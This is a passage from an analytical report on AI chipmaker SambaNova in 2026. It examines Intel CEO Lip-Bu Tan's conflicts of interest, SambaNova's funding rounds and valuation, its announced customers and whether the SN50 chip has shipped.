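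The entry for SambaNova gives the amounts, dates and percentages for the shares, and lists Tan as the company's chairman since 2017. It does not mention that Intel had tried to buy SambaNova, though the disclosure rules probably don't cover talks that came to nothing. A shareholder who read only this entry would also not have learned that Intel was becoming SambaNova's supplier and planning to sell systems with it. The Information reported in June that Intel was a SambaNova customer as well.

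### The argument over Tan's investments

Two corporate governance experts told Reuters that Tan's dealmaking raised concerns. They said he should have sold his investments, placed them in a blind trust or had the board set up a special committee. Former Intel executives were surprised that the directors had not tried to limit his profits from Intel's deals in the industry, according to a New York Times report that Fintool quotes.

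Intel replied that it follows "the highest standards of corporate governance, integrity, and accountability" and that Tan's relationships across the chip industry are invaluable to it. In April 2026 it added that overlap among long-time investors "is expected" in a specialized industry like semiconductors, Reuters reported. The board knew about the potential conflicts when it hired Tan and accepted them because it hoped he could revive the company. Tan does not see a conflict and believes his positions on both sides make him uniquely able to arrange deals that benefit everyone.

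Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, told Reuters that Tan's wide view of the industry was helpful for Intel. Tan's contacts helped bring in $5 billion from Nvidia and $2 billion from SoftBank, far more than Intel has invested in all his startups combined. Daniel Taylor of the Wharton School, one of the two governance experts, thought that Intel should not have to give up good investments because its chief executive is well connected. When he saw the proxy statement in April, he found nothing inherently wrong with the disclosure.

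These arguments support hiring Tan, but they don't show why he has to keep his financial interest in SambaNova. He would still know the same people and understand the same technology if he sold his shares. Intel's argument is stronger for his seat on SambaNova's board, since some scholars think outside board seats give executives valuable strategic information.

One proposed remedy is a blind trust, in which an independent manager controls the investments and doesn't tell the owner what happens to them. This works well for shares that the manager can sell on a stock exchange. It would do little for the SambaNova shares, because Tan would know that the trust still held them until the company went public or someone agreed to buy them.

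A special committee of independent directors, with its own bankers and lawyers, could have negotiated the takeover. That would have been a real improvement on Intel's procedure, in which people who work for Tan negotiate and the audit committee reviews the deals they bring to it. Some lawyers say such committees are not always necessary, and one may well have been excessive for a $35 million investment on the same terms as outside investors. But it would have been a sensible precaution for a $1.6 billion purchase of a company chaired by Intel's chief executive. Intel declined to say whether it had taken any of these steps.

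Selling the shares would remove the financial conflict entirely. Tan has already agreed to do something similar with his Chinese investments. In August 2025, President Trump called him "highly CONFLICTED" over them and demanded his resignation. Tan met Trump on 11 August and promised in a letter shared with Intel's board to give up the holdings and put the proceeds in a blind trust, according to China Money Network's *Intel's China Ties Drew Trump's Scrutiny as CHIPS Funds Were Held* (2026). Selling the SambaNova shares would have been difficult that summer, when the company could hardly find investors. By July 2026, investors were putting in $1 billion at several times the February price. Tan's funds could probably have found a buyer then, but one of them bought more shares.

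## Funding, customers and deliveries

SambaNova raised more than $1.35 billion in 2026 and announced several large customers for the SN50, but as of early December none appears to have confirmed running the chip in its own data centre. The largest commitment comes from a cloud company that two of SambaNova's investors own.

### Two rounds in less than five months

| | February | July |
|---|---|---|
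| Amount | More than $350 million | $1 billion |
| Lead investors | Vista Equity Partners and Cambium Capital | General Atlantic |
| Valuation, including the new money | $1.7 billion to $2 billion (estimated) | $11 billion (announced) |
| Planned use | SN50 production, cloud capacity, software | Capacity, new products, customer deployments |

Vista is an investment firm that specializes in business software and manages more than $110 billion. Cambium is a much smaller venture capital firm that backs new computing hardware. The investors that joined them in February included Intel Capital, Battery Ventures, Mayfield, the Saudi company First Data and accounts advised by T. Rowe Price. BlackRock and GV, which already owned shares, invested again. SambaNova called the round oversubscribed, meaning investors offered more money than it accepted.

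SambaNova did not publish a valuation in February, probably because its valuation had fallen. Both estimates, one from Intel's disclosures and one from an investor, are less than half of the $5.1 billion that Sacra's *SambaNova Systems* gives for 2021.

General Atlantic, which led the July round, and Capital Group, another large contributor, were not on February's list of investors. Having a new lead investor matters because the lead usually negotiates the share price. If only existing shareholders had invested, they could have agreed on a high price to raise the value of the shares they already held. Many of them did invest again, including Vista, Cambium, Intel Capital and A&E, one of the funds linked to Tan. The Qatar Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund, also took part.

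The $1 billion was only a "first close", in which a company takes the money that is ready and can add more later. SambaNova had expected a second close within weeks, but in late October and November, Blake (2026), in *SambaNova Systems Lands Emergys Deal for Agentic AI*, and Nexithon Technologies still put the round at $1 billion, so the second close had either not happened or attracted little attention.

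### What changed between February and July

Investors valued SambaNova at $10 billion in July, before counting the new money. That was five to six times its valuation after the February round. Part of the increase was a recovery from the low valuation that followed the 2025 cash shortage. The company's 2021 valuation was about two and a half to three times the February figure, and the July valuation was double the 2021 one.

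SambaNova also had more to show in July than in February, when its speed figures for the SN50 were projections. By July, Artificial Analysis had tested a working rack, which SambaNova demonstrated at the RAISE Summit in Paris, where it announced the funding. Intel had signed an agreement in April, and according to Nexithon Technologies, Intel and the manufacturer Foxconn joined the work on building the racks in June. Also in June, a new cloud company, Vector Core Compute (VC2), launched with a $3.5 billion commitment to SambaNova, ten times the size of the February round.

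General Atlantic's co-president, Martín Escobari, gave a broader reason, saying that demand for inference was growing "well ahead of supply". If that is true, even a chip with old memory can find buyers, as long as its maker can deliver it. But a shortage also helps competitors, and it will eventually end.

None of this was revenue from the SN50, which had not shipped. The published test covered one model on one rack, and the $3.5 billion commitment came from VC2, a company that Vista and Cambium had set up themselves. SambaNova's $11 billion valuation depends heavily on that commitment. If VC2 spent the money evenly over four years, SambaNova would receive $875 million a year, and the valuation would be about 13 times that annual revenue. Over eight years, it would be about 25 times.

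The working chip and the end of the cash shortage can explain a large part of the increase, because they removed two ways the February investors could have lost everything. The rest is a bet that VC2 and other customers will buy on a scale SambaNova has never supplied.

### Who has ordered what

The customers and partners that SambaNova has named are at very different stages:

| Customer or partner | Plan | Status in early December 2026 | Link to SambaNova's investors |
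|---|---|---|---|
| Vector Core Compute | Cloud service in more than 50 US metropolitan areas | First site in operation with SN40 chips; $3.5 billion committed on undisclosed terms | Joint venture of Vista and Cambium |
| SoftBank Corp. | SN50s in Japanese data centres | Announced | SoftBank led the 2021 round |
| JPMorganChase | SN40s and SN50s on the bank's own premises | Supplier selected; no completed deployment announced | None that SambaNova lists |
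| Oracle | SN50 racks in its cloud data centres | Announced as a plan | None that SambaNova lists |
| Supermicro | Build and sell SN50 racks, initially 10,000 chips | Announced as a plan | None that SambaNova lists |
| Texas Advanced Computing Center | Three times its present SambaNova system | In operation and expanding; chip not stated | None that SambaNova lists |

**Vector Core Compute (VC2)** is the only customer with a sizable published sum. Vista Equity Partners and Cambium launched it as a joint venture on 3 June (Vista Equity Partners, 2026; Kirkland & Ellis, *Kirkland Advises Vista Equity Partners on Launch of Vector Core Compute*, 2026). Its first site, in Los Angeles, began with SN40 chips for decode, and three more are in development in Chicago, Seattle and Phoenix. Liang called VC2 the largest commercial deployment in SambaNova's history.

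Vista describes the $3.5 billion as a "compute commitment to SambaNova", but does not say how many years it covers, how much of it is binding, how much is for SN50s, or whether VC2 will buy racks or rent capacity. Most of the money is probably for SN50s, because VC2 has barely started building and SambaNova wants to sell its newer chip. Spread over 50 metropolitan areas, the commitment averages $70 million each, so the Los Angeles site can account for only a small part of it.

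SoftBank Corp., SoftBank Group's Japanese telecoms company, was the first customer SambaNova named for the SN50. It already hosts SambaNova's cloud service in Japan and plans to use the new chips to offer fast inference to Japanese businesses. Hironobu Tamba, a vice president at SoftBank, described the company as "standardizing on SN50", which suggests more than a trial, but neither company disclosed the number of chips, the value of the deal or a delivery date. Bloomberg's *Intel-Backed SambaNova Raises Cash, Touts SoftBank Chip Contract* (2026) mentions a contract in its headline, but its text says that customers such as SoftBank were preparing to use the technology.

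JPMorganChase chose SambaNova in July as a supplier for AI systems that the bank runs itself. Darrin Alves, who runs the bank's infrastructure technology, said it was excited to deploy the chips and "looking forward to testing" their speed and security. Since the bank still has to test the chips, it has probably not committed to buying many. It could also start with SN40s, which SambaNova has sold for years, rather than SN50s. The selection is still valuable to SambaNova because banks examine a supplier's security closely and other companies notice which suppliers they choose.

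**Oracle** announced its plan on 27 October. SambaNova (2026) said Oracle's cloud division "plans to deploy" SN50 racks for AI labs. Blake describes Oracle as hosting the racks, which leaves open who will own them. If SambaNova or one of its customers pays for the racks and Oracle only provides space and power, the agreement itself gives SambaNova a good location but no sale. AI labs are also demanding customers for this chip because many would want to run their own models, and SambaNova's engineers would first have to adapt the compiler's fused kernels to any model with an unusual design.

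On the same day, Oracle expanded its orders from Nvidia to "multi-gigawatt scale" and added chips from Google and Cerebras, according to Nellis (2026) in *Oracle expands chip supply deal with Nvidia, adds Google and Cerebras offerings*. Oracle seems to be trying several alternatives to Nvidia while buying most of its chips from Nvidia.

**Supermicro** will assemble, test, deliver and support SambaNova's racks, first for neoclouds and government-backed clouds and later for other businesses, under a plan announced on 3 November (SambaNova, 2026). Supermicro is a reseller, so the 10,000 chips in the plan still need buyers. Nexithon Technologies calls the 10,000 a planning figure because the companies disclosed no purchase commitment. Supermicro also sells Nvidia's newest racks, so it loses little if customers prefer those. SambaNova gains a worldwide sales and repair service, which a small chip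 company would need years to build.

SambaNova's smaller agreements suggest more modest demand. In November, SambaNova (2026) reported that the Texas Advanced Computing Center was tripling its SambaNova system with the help of a $5 million award from the US National Science Foundation. This is unusually good evidence of demand because the center has already used the product, but VC2's commitment is 700 times larger than the award. The French cloud company OVHcloud chose SambaNova for one of its AI services in November 2025, before the SN50 came out. In October 2026, SambaNova outsourced part of its customer support to Emergys, a services firm that will help customers set up models, plan capacity and monitor their systems around the clock.

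### Orders from companies that own shares

Vista and Cambium led the February round, and four months later their joint venture promised SambaNova $3.5 billion. An order from a shareholder is weaker evidence of demand than one from an outsider, because the shareholder also gains if the order makes SambaNova look more valuable.

Vista's stake in SambaNova is not public, but an investor with 5% of the company would have held shares worth about $85 million after the February round and $500 million just before the July money arrived. If a large order was responsible for only a quarter of that increase, announcing it would have gained the investor more than $100 million on paper before the customer had bought any new chips.

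But an investor that had to spend $3.5 billion on chips nobody wanted would lose many times more than it had gained on its shares. A binding commitment would therefore show that Vista and Cambium expect to sell the capacity. The commitment shows much less if VC2 can cancel or delay most of its purchases, and the two firms have not published the relevant terms.

VC2 has an outside customer in Together AI, which processes 400 trillion tokens a month. But Vista has secured early access to Together AI's service for the more than 90 companies in its portfolio, so some of the demand VC2 gets through Together AI could come from businesses Vista owns. Those businesses would still need a use for the tokens, and Vista has no obvious reason to make them pay for a poor service. VC2 cannot yet show that buyers unconnected to its owners would fill 50 sites.

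Other companies have weaker links of the same kind. First Data's chairman said his company was investing in SambaNova's platforms to bring AI infrastructure to Saudi Arabia, so it may become a customer too. SoftBank has been a shareholder since at least 2021, but SambaNova did not name it among the investors in either round of 2026. *Inference chip startup SambaNova valued at $11B in $1B funding round* (Deutscher, 2026) also lists JPMorganChase as a July investor, probably by mistake, since SambaNova lists the bank only as a customer.

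Buyers sometimes have good reasons to invest in a young supplier, such as securing deliveries or making sure the company survives long enough to repair what it sells. Vista also had the chance to examine SambaNova's technology and accounts before investing, which few ordinary customers can do. The orders from shareholders therefore have some value as evidence, but JPMorganChase's tests and the expansion in Texas are better evidence of whether the chips can win customers on their merits.

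### How much 10,000 chips would be

Supermicro's plan comes to 625 racks at 16 chips per rack. The racks would draw 12.5 megawatts at an average of 20 kilowatts each, the figure a SambaNova executive also gave in Fierce Network's *SambaNova targets AI inference boom with chips built for existing data centers*. A data centre also has to be able to meet peak power demand. Nexithon Technologies gives 16 kilowatts for a node of eight chips, or 32 for a full rack, which would raise the total to 20 megawatts. The networking racks and the GPUs for prefill would need additional power.

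A single one-gigawatt site for Nvidia's chips would use 80 times as much power as the 625 SN50 racks use on average, and Oracle's new agreement with Nvidia covers several gigawatts. Together, the 10,000 SN50s could read 18,400 terabytes per second from memory, as much as 32 of Nvidia's 72-GPU Blackwell racks, which would need less than 4 megawatts. The SN50s could still generate more tokens than those racks at very high speeds per user, where GPUs leave most of their bandwidth unused. For SambaNova, 10,000 chips would be a big step up from demonstrations with one or two racks, but they would be a very small number compared with Nvidia's sales.

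### Whether the SN50 has shipped

In February, SambaNova promised to ship the SN50 "later this year", and in April it promised the joint system with Intel for the second half of 2026. By early December there was no public sign that it had shipped the chip in quantity.

SambaNova has run the SN50 on one and two racks, two outside companies have measured its speed, and it was shown at the Supercomputing conference in November. These were tests and demonstrations. Nexithon Technologies describes the July setup as a preview system. Deutscher wrote that month that SambaNova "ships" the chip in a 16-chip rack, but this describes how the company packages the chip and does not report a delivery.

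The later announcements also describe future plans. In late October, Oracle was planning to deploy its racks, and in November, Supermicro and SambaNova had yet to develop theirs. On 18 November, Anthony reported that SambaNova was looking for space in existing data centres but did not mention any SN50s already installed there. VC2's site in Los Angeles, the operating deployment that SambaNova has described in most detail, opened with the older chip.

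SambaNova has most likely delivered few SN50s or none. It issued a press release about a support contract, so it would probably also have announced its first SN50 customer in production. It may have delivered some racks without announcing them, most likely to SoftBank or JPMorganChase, neither of which has to disclose what it installs. SambaNova could still keep its February promise by shipping a few racks before the end of December, since it never said how many it would ship. Supplying VC2 and Supermicro will require far more chips, and enough of the ageing HBM2E memory for them.

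### Price and revenue

SambaNova has not published a price for the SN50, so any estimate of what Supermicro's plan might be worth is rough. Nellis reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said the company's Vera Rubin systems can bring in up to $40 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, 12.5 megawatts would bring in $500 million, or $50,000 per SN50 and $800,000 per rack. SambaNova will have difficulty charging that much because the SN50 has a twelfth of a Rubin GPU's memory bandwidth.

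The other calculation uses SambaNova's promise that a rack pays for itself in six months. If the promise holds and a rack earns at most $315,000 in that time, as estimated earlier, each rack can cost no more than that, and all 625 would sell for less than $200 million in total. VC2 would have to buy 4,375 racks, with 70,000 chips, to spend $3.5 billion at $800,000 each, and even more racks at a lower price. Either way, VC2's commitment is many times larger than Supermicro's plan, and SambaNova's valuation depends far more on it.

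SambaNova is a private company and does not have to publish its revenue. In February it reported "record bookings and revenue" for 2025, without figures. Bookings are orders that customers have signed, while revenue generally counts only what the company has delivered, so a large order can produce record bookings long before it adds much revenue. A record also means little without the earlier figures, especially for a company that laid off staff and looked for a buyer that year. Blake writes that SambaNova beat its sales plan for the financial year that ended in January 2026, but gives neither a source nor the size of the plan.

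All of those sales came from older chips and services, since the SN50 was not yet available. SambaNova will record revenue from SN50 racks only as it delivers them, so most of that revenue cannot arrive before 2027, even if every plan announced in 2026 goes ahead.
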